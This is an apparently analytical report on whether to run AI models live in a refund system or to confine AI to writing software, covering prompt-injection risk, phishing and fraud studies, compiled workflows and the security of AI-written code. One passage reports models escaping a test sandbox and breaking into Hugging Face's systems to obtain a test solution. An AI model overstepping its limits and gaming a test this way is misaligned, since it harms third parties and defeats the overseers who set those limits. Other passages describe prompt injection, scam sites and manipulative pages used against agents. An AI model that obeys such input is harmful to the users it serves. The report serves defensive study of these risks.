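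Human backup worked well when the agent couldn't handle a request. Those chats took longer, but ratings held up. But when the monitoring software called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated, ratings were 0.93 points lower than in comparable chats handled by a person throughout, and the share of customers who had to make contact again was 6 percentage points higher. The workers also made less effort in these chats, perhaps because they thought it was too late to turn them around.

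Some of the benefit appeared in chats that did not involve the agent. Workers who had the agent switched between conversations less often, and customers rated these chats 0.09 points higher. Models have become much better since August 2024, so an agent today could probably finish far more than one chat in 50. It is less certain whether customers now like it better.

### Defence at machine speed

In security, the argument for running a model live is that people respond too slowly. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) that attackers use AI to find and exploit weaknesses sooner, leaving defenders less time to respond. The agency suggests that AI could sort alerts and, when incidents coincide, carry out several response plans in parallel "at machine speed".

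In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, models including GPT-5.6 Sol escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models, to get the solution to the test. OpenAI had deliberately left off its usual safeguards. According to GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate responded that agents could become a "force multiplier" for defenders, but that organisations should begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses. The incident supports both points, since the models went well beyond what their operators intended.

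The agency's own conditions remove some of the speed. It wants a person to approve any high-impact action or change to a system, and would let AI act alone only when the action is narrow, approved in advance and reversible. Disconnecting a suspicious laptop might qualify. An ordinary program can disconnect a laptop just as quickly, so the model contributes by recognising when to do it. In the Binance theft, a fixed limit on transfers would have reacted as fast as any model.

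A model is more useful when an attack doesn't fit a rule, and the agency lists unfamiliar incidents among a model's uses. But the agency illustrates its case with scenarios rather than measurements, and it tells buyers to ask vendors for figures from real operations.

Some such figures come from *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent built for a large American university's security operations centre. Analysts there check alerts for signs of a break-in. The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the work. The agent read an alert, looked up the devices and addresses involved, and drafted a report. All its tools were read-only, so a bad run could waste an investigation but couldn't change the centre's systems.

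Six analysts used the tool on 108 alerts between April and July 2026. They reused at least part of its draft in 91% of cases and agreed with its verdict in 67%. The three main users appeared to save 30% to 50% of their time, though this is based on their own estimates of how long the work used to take. They also chose which alerts to give it, and the researchers who evaluated the tool had built it themselves.

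The agent marked 40 alerts as uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of those were the same alert, triggered by a kind of network tunnel that students often set up. The analysts knew students did this, but the agent lacked that local information. Someone could have written it down as a rule.

The agent saved minutes on each alert, which helps a busy team, but Banstola and colleagues did not test whether it could stop an automated attack in progress. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, does not answer that question either. It reports that an agent identified 97.1% of 475 genuine attacks, compared with a typical 85% to 90% for analysts, but the analysts' figure comes from general industry data rather than the same test. The agent also mistook 85 of 319 false alarms for attacks.

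### People are deceived too

An agent that falls for 2% of attacks may still improve on the process it replaces. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a review of phishing studies, describes an experiment in which 7,225 students received imitation phishing emails. On average 13.3% clicked, and 37.3% did so when the message threatened their course registration.

Professionals also make many mistakes. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested 167 security analysts on real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts without AI missed 21% of the malicious emails, and 58% of the emails they called malicious were harmless. Those who had Microsoft's agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. That figure assumes an agent that makes no mistakes. When the agent was right about 80% of the time and a higher share of the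 emails were malicious, the improvement was about threefold. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

*Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared how people and models advised an investor, who was sometimes already enthusiastic about a fraudulent scheme. The 1,201 human participants endorsed the frauds 13% to 14% of the time in their first reply, and the seven models never did. But the models also endorsed sound, low-risk funds less often than people did (44% versus 78%). The participants were members of the public, so the result is little evidence of how models compare with trained fraud staff.

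The models in that experiment only had to give an opinion, whereas an agent in production has a task to finish, and this difference seems to matter a great deal. For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites and sent agents to them with ordinary requests, such as booking a rental. Depending on the model, the agents made the payment or disclosure the scam sought on 11% to 35% of the sites. When asked whether the sites were scams, the same models recognised 88% to 100% of them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98% but fell for 35%. Some agents noted that the terms looked suspicious and then paid anyway, treating the user's request as permission. A one-sentence warning made the agents harder to deceive, but they completed fewer tasks on legitimate sites.

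Wu and colleagues had no human comparison group, but *DECEPTICON* (2025) tested both people and agents on web pages designed to manipulate visitors into choices they wouldn't otherwise make. The designs worked on people in 31% to 33% of tasks and on agents in more than 70%. Those agents are at least a year old, and the gap may have narrowed. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) contrasts human failure rates of roughly 9% to 20% in phishing simulations with rates above 97% for some AI email agents, but the researchers had searched for instructions that made the agents fail. A company comparing an agent with its staff therefore needs figures for both on the same job, which published studies rarely provide.

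### Why equal error rates don't mean equal risk

An agent that makes mistakes as often as a clerk can still be more dangerous, because its mistakes can happen in many places at once. Suppose 1,000 shops each have a 2% chance of falling for a particular email, so that on average 20 will. If each shop has its own clerk and the clerks' mistakes are independent, the number will be about 20, and there is almost no chance that it will reach 100. If all the shops use the same model and it responds identically everywhere, there is a 98% chance that none will fall for the email and a 2% chance that all 1,000 will.

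Real deployments fall in between, because shops write different instructions and a model's output varies. But Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found that their best emails against one company's model mostly worked on other companies' models too. An attacker can also practise in private on a widely sold model before writing to any shop, which isn't possible with a shop's clerk.

Speed makes this worse. An agent that approves a refund every ten seconds approves 360 in an hour. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each needs 12 hours to check them, and the money may be gone by then.

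Reviewers may also become less alert once an agent has judged something harmless. Bono labelled some malicious emails as harmless and attached a plausible justification. Analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46% of these emails, while analysts working without AI missed 17%. Seeing the verdict did not make analysts significantly more likely to accept false alarms. Most of the productivity gain in Bono's trial also came from not showing analysts the emails the agent had cleared, so nobody would catch the malicious ones it missed.

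*Are You Sure?* (2026) tested 303 people who worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. Only 2.7% identified the deception, although three quarters had said they felt confident about spotting AI risks. So replacing a clerk with an agent and a human reviewer doesn't remove human error, and it may give the reviewer a harder job than the clerk had.

### Would a ban drive staff to unapproved tools?

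Some employees say a ban would make them hide their use of AI. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) reports interviews with blind and low-vision software professionals. Some of their employers had banned generative AI completely. One interviewee described having to choose between breaking the rule and being slower than colleagues. Three used the tools anyway on personal laptops.

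Larger surveys suggest that such rule-breaking is common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'* reports on a survey by PagerDuty, a software company, in which two in three office workers said they had used AI tools they knew their employer didn't permit. Samsung banned generative AI in 2023 after finding that staff had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

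This evidence doesn't establish that bans cause the problem. Samsung's leak came before its ban, and the surveys don't compare similar companies with and without bans. Restrictions also appear to stop some people. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025), based on a survey of 18,000 Danish workers, found that employers' restrictions often held them back. Data breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of unapproved AI, according to IBM figures also cited in *Detecting Shadow AI*, but such organisations may have weak security generally.

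The argument is also mostly about chatbots for staff, which is a different decision from putting a model in the refund system. The shop could choose design (a) and still give its employees an approved chatbot. But when the program sends difficult emails to a clerk with a long queue, the clerk might paste them into a personal chatbot and follow its advice. The shop would then have a model in its refund process, with no logs and no control over where the customers' data goes.

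### What the refund agent is worth

Suppose the shop receives 200,000 requests a year and an agent handles each one for $3 less than staff would. (All the figures for the shop are invented.) The agent then saves $600,000 a year. The shop caps the agent's refunds at $100 each and 50 a day, so an attacker who has found a way to make it pay can take at most $5,000 a day. If attackers drain the maximum for *D* days in a year before somebody notices, the net gain in dollars is

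600,000 − 5,000*D*

which reaches zero at 120 days.

Without the caps, only the account balance limits the loss. If the account holds $2 million, one successful attack could cost more than three years of savings. The agent would still pay for itself on average if the chance of such an attack were below 30% a year, but a shop that can't survive losing $2 million shouldn't rely on the average.

The first row below assumes ten days of undetected theft a year, and each of the others changes one assumption.

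| Assumption | Yearly saving | Yearly loss to attacks | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 saved per request, caps in place, ten days of theft | $600,000 | $50,000 | $550,000 |
| Theft goes unnoticed for 180 days | $600,000 | $900,000 | −$300,000 |
| No caps, and one attack empties the account | $600,000 | $2,000,000 | −$1,400,000 |
| The saving falls to $0.50 per request | $100,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
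| Half of all requests are refunds, and staff handle those above the daily cap | $354,750 | $50,000 | $304,750 |
| One request in 100 loses a customer worth $100 | $400,000 | $50,000 | $350,000 |
| A program with no live model could make the same saving on 70% of requests | $180,000 | $50,000 | $130,000 |

The caps limit how much the shop can lose in a day, and the time to detection determines how many days the losses continue. A thief who takes $500 a day might go unnoticed all year and still cost the shop only $182,500. The caps also leave many legitimate refunds to staff. If half the requests are for refunds, the shop gets about 274 refund requests a day, and the agent can pay only 50 of them. An attacker who uses up the daily allowance also leaves honest customers waiting for staff.

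The $3 saving may not last. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 for each customer problem it resolves, which is more than many offshore workers cost. It expects data centres to become more expensive, subsidised prices to end and more complex uses to need more computing. If the AI cost $3 per request, the shop would still save $3 only if its staff cost $6 per request. The number of lost customers in the table is a guess, but Alibaba's lower ratings are a reason not to assume it is zero.

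The loss column should include only fraud that staff would have stopped. If clerks already lose $40,000 a year to the same tricks, the extra loss in the first row is $10,000. However, the caps do not limit the theft of customer data, which could easily cost more than the refunds.

The last row matters most to a shop that hasn't yet chosen a design. The $600,000 figure comes from comparing the agent with doing everything by hand. If ordinary software could handle 140,000 of the requests, the shop would be taking on the risks of a live model for the sake of the remaining 60,000.

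## How does restricting AI to writing software work, and what does it cost?

In the shop's accounts, a program with no live model could handle 140,000 of the 200,000 requests a year. A model can write that program before it goes into use, as in design (a).

### From a written rule to a running program

The shop would go through five steps:

1. Staff write a specification. It sets out the 30-day limit, the price cap, the rule about the original card and the $200 threshold for staff approval. It also says what should happen to an email that the program can't interpret.
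2. A model writes the program and a set of tests.
3. Developers read the code and run it on old emails for which they know the right outcome. They correct errors themselves or send them back to the model.
4. The shop releases that version with access to order records and the refund function, and nothing else.
5. The program handles each email without calling a model. When the policy changes, the shop starts again at step 1.

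The third step is necessary because a model doesn't work like a compiler, the software that translates a programming language into instructions for a processor. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, explains the difference. Python guarantees that `result = x + y` performs an addition, but "Refunds within 30 days" leaves open whether the day of delivery counts and what happens if an order arrives in two parcels. The model's code will handle these cases one way or another, and the shop will learn how only if somebody tests them or reads the code carefully.

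Once the program is running, no email can give it new instructions. If *f* is the released program, *x* the email and *s* the shop's records, then

action = *f*(*x*, *s*)

The email can affect which branch of *f* runs, but it can't add a branch. When the customer asks for $900 for an $80 jumper and includes a fake notice from management, the program extracts the order number and the sum, finds that $900 exceeds the price, and rejects the request, whether or not anyone recognises the notice as an attack.

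Restricting AI to writing software removes prompt injection from the running system, but not the risk of SQL injection, which Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* traces to early web applications. The model may also have written other flaws into the program before release.

A fixed program also gives the same answer whenever it receives the same email and records, so a developer can replay a disputed refusal and find the line of code responsible. It follows rules more reliably than a model does, too. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) tested this on travel planning, where a typical rule is that an itinerary must not repeat a restaurant. A model may ignore that rule if it appears only in its instructions, but a line of code can reject every repeat. The system tested had the rules and the order of the work in code and called a model only for bounded tasks. It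 broke 11 constraints, compared with 275 for the best earlier system using the same model. Even so, only 36% of its plans met every requirement (up from 18%), so enforcing the rules did not ensure good plans. Experts designed the workflow, though a model could draft the code.

### The Compiled AI experiments

The most detailed study of compiled workflows in business is by Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*. Its lead authors work for XY.AI Labs, a company in this business. Their definition has three parts:

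- The model runs once, when it generates the program, and not for each transaction.
- No model controls the order of the work. If a step needs a model at run time, it is a bounded call whose format and trigger developers set in advance.
- Every program passes four stages of validation before release.

The second part loosens the first considerably, since a system can meet the definition and still call a model on every transaction.

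The process starts with a structured description of the workflow. The model writes only the business logic, usually 20 to 50 lines, which slots into a tested template that handles things like database connections. The four validation stages then run in order:

1. **Security.** Scanning tools look for known kinds of flaws, such as SQL injection and exposed passwords, without running the code.
2. **Syntax.** Other tools check that the code is well formed and that it uses numbers, text and other types of data consistently.
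3. **Execution.** The program runs on test inputs in an isolated environment.
4. **Accuracy.** The system compares the program's outputs with answers known to be right.

If the program fails a stage, the model gets the error message and tries again. No stage requires a person to read the code, and the scanners missed 5 of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs, though they raised no false alarms on 20 sound ones.

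The first experiment used 400 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, in which a system chooses the right function for a request in plain English and fills in the function's input values. The compiled programs completed 384 tasks (96%) without using any model tokens at run time. They typically took 4.5 milliseconds, compared with about two seconds for a direct call to Claude Opus 4.5. They always gave the same output for the same input, which the direct calls did 95% of the time.

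All 16 failures came to light before release, before a wrong answer could reach a customer. But the accuracy stage could catch them only because the benchmark comes with correct answers. A shop would have to prepare its own correct answers, and the stage would miss mistakes on any kind of email the shop forgot to include.

The second experiment was harder. It used 5,680 invoices from many suppliers, with varied layouts and poor scans.

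| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Compiled program with bounded model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds |
| Model called directly | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |

Without a model, the program found 10% of customer names and 9% of currency amounts. (Trooskens and colleagues describe the gap in key fields as 80 percentage points, but it is about 60 by their own figures.) Better patterns might have narrowed the gap, though it is hard to write a rule for where the customer's name appears on thousands of unfamiliar invoices. The compiled program with bounded calls matched the direct model on key fields and did somewhat better on line items. It was usually faster, but retries of up to three minutes raised its average time to 10.3 seconds.

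Compiling effectively eliminates the attack surface for prompt injection while the program runs in the first experiment, but only shrinks it in the second. Trooskens and colleagues describe the effect both ways, in different passages. In the second experiment, the program sends text from every invoice to a model, and whoever wrote the invoice chose that text. A malicious supplier can't make the program skip a step or call a new tool, but might get the model to return a false total, and the format check would accept any total that looks like a number.

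In an example from the paper's appendix, a program decides whether an insurer will pay for a GLP-1 drug, a type of medicine for diabetes and obesity. A model reads the patient's notes and returns four facts, and ordinary code makes the decision. If the model reports a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes, the code approves the claim without considering weight or earlier treatment. The code sends implausible blood sugar readings to a person, but it does not check the diagnosis. Anyone who could make the model return "true" for that diagnosis would get the drug approved, even though no model controls the order of the steps.

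### When does a compiled program pay for itself?

A compiled program costs tokens to generate and then saves tokens on each transaction. If generating it takes *G* tokens, a live model uses *L* tokens per transaction and the compiled program uses *C*, the break-even number of transactions is

*N* = *G* / (*L* − *C*)

In the function-calling experiment, *G* was 9,600, *L* was 552 and *C* was zero, so the break-even point, *N*, was 9,600/552, or about 17 transactions. After 1,000 transactions, the live model would have used 552,000 tokens, 57 times as many as the compiled program. If bounded calls brought *C* to 300 tokens per transaction, the break-even point would rise to about 38 transactions.

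The formula leaves out labor, which usually costs far more than tokens. At the prices Trooskens and colleagues used, a live call cost about 2.15 cents. If developers spent four hours on the specification and review at $100 an hour, the program would need to handle about 18,600 transactions to recover the $400. An organization with 200,000 requests a year would reach that number in about five weeks. For a task that comes up 50 times a year, the program would save only about a dollar annually.

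An academic test with no commercial interest found similar savings in computing costs. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) had one agent turn records of another agent successfully doing a task into a workflow. Each step was ordinary code, a model's choice from a list of options, or free text from a model. The workflow rejected any choice not on the list, and free text could never determine which step came next.

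The experiment covered three chores in a simulated set of phone apps, with ten new cases of each. The break-even figures include the cost of the agent's original runs and of compiling the workflow, but not human time.

| Chore | Model calls per run | Solved by the compiled workflow | Solved by the agent | Runs to break even | Solved when compiled from a single example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow popular artists in a genre | 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 50 | 10 of 10 |
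| Move one alarm and turn off the rest | 2 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 41 | 4 of 10 |
| Delete songs by year of release | 0 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 31 | 2 of 10 |

The median run took 0.6 seconds instead of the agent's 46 and cost 98 times less, though this saved only about a quarter of a cent per run. The song workflow needed no model because code could find the year and a word such as "before" in the request. The artist workflow still needed one model call to match the request to one of the genres in the app.

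The last column shows that a compiled workflow can easily fit its examples too closely. From a single recorded run, the compiling agent could not tell which details would vary, so it built one particular alarm or year comparison into the procedure. Three examples were enough to fix this. However, every form of request in the test had also appeared in the full set of examples, so the experiment shows that the workflows handled new data but gives little evidence about new forms of request.

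*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) reports results from live use at Microsoft, where agents handle tens of thousands of cloud network incidents a month. An agent investigates each new kind of problem. If it keeps solving the problem the same way, the system replaces the agent's reasoning with code in stages. The system removes the last model call only after at least 50 successful runs, a full set of tests and a human review of the logic. After eight months, about 45% of runs used no model, 30% used one for particular steps, and 25% still needed an agent. The cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents doubled. Malik, who works for Microsoft, had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed to the lower cost.

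### Few organisations do this for security

Most published arguments for keeping models out of the running system concern cost, reliability or speed. Robert Greiner's *AI Belongs in Your Dev Pipeline, Not Your Product* is about speed, though its title sounds like a security policy. He describes a software company that spent months building an AI dashboard to predict which customers would leave. The dashboard rarely changed what users did, and their requests for ordinary features piled up while it was being built. He thinks the engineers should have used AI to build those features faster. Security appears only in a short list of unsolved problems. He also approves of teams whose agents monitor live applications and fix bugs without human help, which would put a model back in production with the power to change code.

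*LLMs Writing Code?* (Rempe, 2025), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, comes closer to the security argument. Rempe says that letting a model write code is powerful but letting it execute code is dangerous, partly because of prompt injection. She recommends running generated code in an isolated environment, requiring human approval for risky actions, and having trusted software rather than the model control permissions. She doesn't ask companies to remove models from live systems.

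KeePassXC, a free password manager, allows AI in development but not in the product. Linuxiac's *KeePassXC Clarifies AI Policy* quotes the developers: "There are no AI features inside KeePassXC and there never will be." They use AI to review code and draft small changes, but not for sensitive parts such as cryptography. The article says the project merges no AI-generated code, but it also describes maintainers revising AI drafts and putting them through the normal review. The policy is easier for KeePassXC to follow than for most companies, because a password manager stores and retrieves exact values and has little use for a model's judgement.

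*AI Aikido*, from a small software project called CLI Agent Harness, gives the clearest statement of the restriction as a defence against prompt injection. It calls the pattern "Design-Time Stochastic, Runtime Deterministic". A model drafts the definitions of tools and policies in advance, and no model takes part in security decisions while the system runs. *AI Aikido* argues that a defence will eventually fail if it relies on a model to classify every input correctly.

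Because there are few public examples, there is no good record of how organisations fare when they adopt this rule for security. The best measurements come from people who were trying to save money. Many companies may still work this way, since a bank that uses AI to write ordinary payment software has no reason to announce that the software contains no model.

### Small languages that people can check

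Even if a company keeps the model out of production, someone has to judge the code it wrote. *Why I Don't Want an LLM Generating Java Business Logic* (Verhas, 2026) describes a model that writes a discount rule in Java. The manager who knows which customers should get the discount can't read the code. The programmer can, but approves it because it looks reasonable, without knowing whether the thresholds are right.

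A rule written in Java can also open files, make network connections and start other programs, though it only needs to calculate a discount. Reviewers can look for dangerous commands, but they have to think of every one. Verhas would rather have the model write in a small language that contains only the operations the job needs. He is building such a language, called BUBAS.

In an invented language of this kind, the shop's refund policy might look like this:

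```
order = FIND_ORDER(order_number, sender)
IF DAYS_SINCE_DELIVERY(order) > 30 THEN REFUSE "too late"
ELSE IF amount > PRICE_PAID(order) THEN REFUSE "above price"
ELSE IF amount > 200 THEN ASK_STAFF
ELSE REFUND_TO_ORIGINAL_CARD(order, amount)
```

The shop's manager could read this rule and notice, for example, that it gives nobody extra time at Christmas. If the model wrote a line to export the customer database, the program wouldn't run, even without an explicit ban, because the language has no command for that.

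*DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, makes a different case for the same practice. A DSL, or domain-specific language, is a language built for one kind of work. According to the article, models write such languages reliably after seeing only a few examples, because there are few ways to say the same thing. A small language usually comes with a checker. The checker can report, for example, that a program selected an action before choosing a client, and the model can use that message to correct its draft.

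Both authors acknowledge limits to this approach. Somebody who understands the business has to choose the operations, and Verhas concedes that each one can still do anything its developers build into it. If a bug in `REFUND_TO_ORIGINAL_CARD` let it pay any card, the five lines above would look just as safe. His language also has no limit on how long a program runs, so a faulty rule could loop forever. The article on Fowler's site adds that nobody can fully specify a large system in advance, because many design decisions emerge only while people build it, though this matters little for something as small as a refund policy.

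### Unforeseen inputs

A program can also be wrong without anyone noticing. If an email reads, "No need for a refund on order 48231. The $40 voucher you sent was fine," the program in (a) pays $40 because the email contains one order number and one clear sum. It will do the same for every similar email until a person spots the pattern and changes the rule.

Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *AUTO*, measured this kind of failure. Their start-up, RightNow AI, built a system that turns an agent's repeated decisions into programs and sends unfamiliar inputs back to the agent. They tested it on a stream of 300 support tickets whose categories changed three times. When the check for unfamiliar inputs was too loose, the compiled program kept applying old categories to new kinds of tickets. As a result, 48.9% of its answers were wrong, and nothing signalled an error.

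A stricter check sends more cases to the agent or to staff, which costs more but keeps the program from acting on cases it has misread. The shop could make its program refuse any email with more than, say, 30 words outside the phrases it recognises. Staff would then get many emails the program could have handled correctly, and the number of automated requests would fall below 140,000.

### Maintenance when the world changes

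A program that worked at release can fail when something around it changes. In Malik's network, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output, and a program that read the old format failed. The system automatically put a model back into that workflow and removed it after a series of successful runs.

Under a strict development-time rule, staff would have to do the work until developers released a corrected program. Malik's approach avoids the delay but makes prompt injection possible again, because any input the program can't process goes to a model. This may be acceptable for network equipment, since strangers don't usually write its output, but anyone can send the refund shop an email that the program can't process.

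Maintenance also raises the number of transactions a program must handle to break even. If the shop's program needed 50 hours of developer time a year at $100 an hour, maintenance would cost $5,000, which is small compared with the $420,000 saved by automating 140,000 requests at $3 each. A company with 300 small workflows that each needed the same maintenance would spend $1.5 million a year, and many of those workflows might handle too few transactions to justify $5,000 each.

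### Tasks that resist rules

Some tasks don't follow a rule that can be written as a program. Before compiling anything, Jaber and Jaber gave an agent the same inputs at least twice and counted how often its outputs matched exactly. They always matched when it sorted tickets or chose where to send them, but only 17.5% of the time when it wrote summaries. Two different summaries can both be good, so the mismatches aren't errors, but they do mean that a program can't simply reproduce the agent's answers. Even consistent outputs don't guarantee that a task can be compiled. The agent was perfectly consistent at extracting fields from text, yet the system could not produce a program for that.

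tianpan.co's *When Code Beats the Model*, a programmer's blog post, offers four questions for deciding whether code can replace a model call. Can developers list every valid output? Does the job need exactly the same answer each time? Do the inputs follow a known set of patterns? Would a model be too slow or expensive at this volume? If all four answers are yes, the post recommends code. Checking a date or applying a price rule passes easily, while summarising a medical document fails at the first question.

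The post also argues that if developers need code to validate a model's answer, they should probably have used code to produce it. That is sometimes true, but checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. In the email about the torn jumper, ordinary code could try both order numbers and keep the one that matches the account. But customers could phrase "half of my eighty dollars" in hundreds of other ways, and no developer will list them all. Once a model has turned the phrase into $40, one line of code can compare that with the price.

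### Choosing between (a) and (b)

Before adding a model, the shop can set up a web form that lists the customer's recent orders and asks for an amount, which would remove most of the muddled emails. Customers would have to fill in the form, and some would email anyway, but the program would no longer have to interpret what the rest meant.

In design (b), the same program also makes a bounded model call for each remaining email. If this lets the program handle 40,000 of the 60,000 requests that (a) leaves to staff, the shop saves another $120,000 a year at $3 per request. Model fees for all 60,000 would be about $1,300 at 2.15 cents a call. This design is less secure than (a) because strangers' text reaches a model again, although the program can check both values the model returns.

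If the shop asks the model whether the customer deserves a refund, the answer is still a single value in a fixed format, but the shop has no record to check it against, and the customer who wrote the email has a strong reason to influence it. The shop could send the email to staff when the model answers "no" and still require the ordinary checks before any payment. A false "yes" would then get the customer only what the written policy already allows. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) applies a related design to web browsing, but it has a live model write a new program for each request, so it doesn't confine AI to development.

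## Does keeping AI in development remove the risk?

Under design (a), an attacker can still exploit a flaw that the model wrote into the refund program. The attacker can also tamper with the program before release through the computers and services that developers and their coding agents use.

### How secure is AI-written code?

Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six coding agents on 450 tasks in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They removed the code containing each of 150 real vulnerabilities and asked the agents to write a replacement, which could be a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Hidden tests checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

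The agents wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but wrote code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest score. A developer who accepted the code because it worked would usually have accepted the vulnerability too.

These flaw rates come from tasks where a real project once introduced a vulnerability, and the selection favoured hard cases, so they don't apply to code in general. Wu and colleagues also compared the agents with one another rather than with human programmers. In a sense the human score on this test is zero, since the projects' own developers wrote the vulnerable versions. An agent that avoids a quarter of those mistakes may be no worse than the people who made them. Some agents reproduced a project's original code from memory, including the flaw, which is less likely to happen with a new refund program.

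For four of the models, Wu and colleagues repeated the test with one extra sentence that asked for secure code.

| Model | Code works | Works and is secure | Works and is secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Three of the four evidently knew more about security than they applied unprompted. Even with the reminder, though, most of the code stayed insecure.

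How often the agents wrote secure code depended on the kind of flaw. Without the reminder, their code was secure in 34.3% of tasks that involved memory safety, but in only 0.7% of tasks where the danger was revealing information that the program should withhold. Memory flaws can often be prevented with a check on the line being written, such as whether a value fits into the space reserved for it. The instructions for the other tasks didn't state who was allowed to see what. The shop should therefore write such rules into its specification, including ones that seem obvious, like never showing one customer another customer's order.

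Other studies report very different rates. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises a study by Wessling, in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and one by Schreiber and Tippe, who scanned 7,703 files attributed to AI tools in public GitHub repositories and found at least one detectable flaw in 12.1% of them. *Broken by Default* (2026) reports flaws in an average of 55.8% of outputs from seven models, each given 500 prompts. Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, confirmed 1,055 of those flaws.

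Most of this spread probably comes from the choice of code. A prompt that calls for risky integer arithmetic gives the model a chance to make a well-known mistake, whereas an ordinary file on GitHub may contain nothing worth attacking. Scanners also miss flaws, so 12.1% is probably too low even for ordinary files. These rates can't be used to tell whether AI makes software less secure, because there is no comparison with people doing the same work.

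Newer models seem to do somewhat better. Wessling found no improvement in newer and larger models, but more recent work cited by researchers at ETH Zurich found fewer vulnerabilities in newer models' code. In *Broken by Default*, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced flawed code for 54.0% of prompts, compared with 62.4% for the older GPT-4o. Both are now far behind the best models. Wu and colleagues found a gap between 2026 models' ability to write working code and their ability to write secure code, which suggests that security has improved much less.

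### Copied mistakes

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) examines what happens when an agent adds to a project that already has flaws. The researchers gave agents the same task in two versions of a project, which differed only in how secure some similar code elsewhere was. In 20 pairs of tasks from five widely used C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower on average when the similar code was flawed.

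The effect was much weaker in a second experiment, where agents wrote a new web application in a folder next to existing ones. Flawed existing applications lowered the share of correct and secure new ones by an average of 3.4 percentage points, compared with having no existing applications there. The agents didn't need the existing code for that task, so they had less reason to imitate it. Warning them to be careful about existing code reduced the copying but did not stop it.

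When asked to review their own flawed solutions, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. If 20% of a company's new programs had flaws of this kind, finding and fixing them at that rate would leave about 6% flawed and would take only a second request per program. But Sun and colleagues ran these reviews only on code they knew to be flawed, so the figure doesn't measure false alarms.

This gives the shop a reason to repair old code before letting an agent extend it. Suppose the refund program fails to check that an order belongs to the person requesting the refund. An agent that later adds exchanges may well copy the omission, and the shop would have to find and fix it in both places.

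### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Agents now write much of the software that companies release. Sun and colleagues cite Google, which attributes 75% of its new code to agents, and a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 68% of whom used coding agents daily at work.

Reading hasn't sped up in the same way. In the largest tasks that Wu and colleagues set, the code to be replaced averaged 4,120 lines. A reviewer who carefully reads 300 lines an hour (an invented but plausible speed) would need almost 14 hours for that. If agents deliver *w* lines a day and the reviewers can read *r*, the number of unread lines after *t* days is

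(*w* − *r*) × *t*

With 10,000 lines arriving and 6,000 read each day, the team is 80,000 lines behind after 20 working days. The backlog keeps growing until the team either accepts less code or reads it less carefully. Reading less carefully is tempting, and *Securing AI-Generated Code* also describes research by Ji and colleagues, who found that developers trust generated code too much, skip critical review, and rate it as more secure than human code despite evidence to the contrary.

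Models can do some of the reviewing. The best agent in Wu and colleagues' test wrote secure, working code for 113 of the 450 tasks, but at least one of the six agents tested did so for 198. Since different models make different mistakes, a model from another developer should catch some flaws the first model would miss. However, none of the agents succeeded on the other 252 tasks, and the AI reviews of the Coldcard bitcoin device missed a very expensive flaw.

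The refund shop's program is short enough for someone to read in ten minutes and discuss with the manager who wrote the policy. A company that has agents rewrite its entire website can't review the code this way.

### From a developer's computer to the live system

New code normally reaches production through a build and release pipeline, a series of automated jobs that turn source code into running software. For the refund program, it might work like this:

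1. A developer or a coding agent changes the code and sends it to the repository, the shared store of the shop's source code.
2. The pipeline downloads the packages the program needs, which are pieces of software written by other people, and builds the program.
3. It runs the tests.
4. If the tests pass, and a person approves where the shop requires it, the pipeline uses a release credential to install the new version.

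The pipeline must be able to replace the refund program, because that is its purpose. Anyone who takes control of step 4 can therefore install a different program and doesn't need to trick the existing one with an email.

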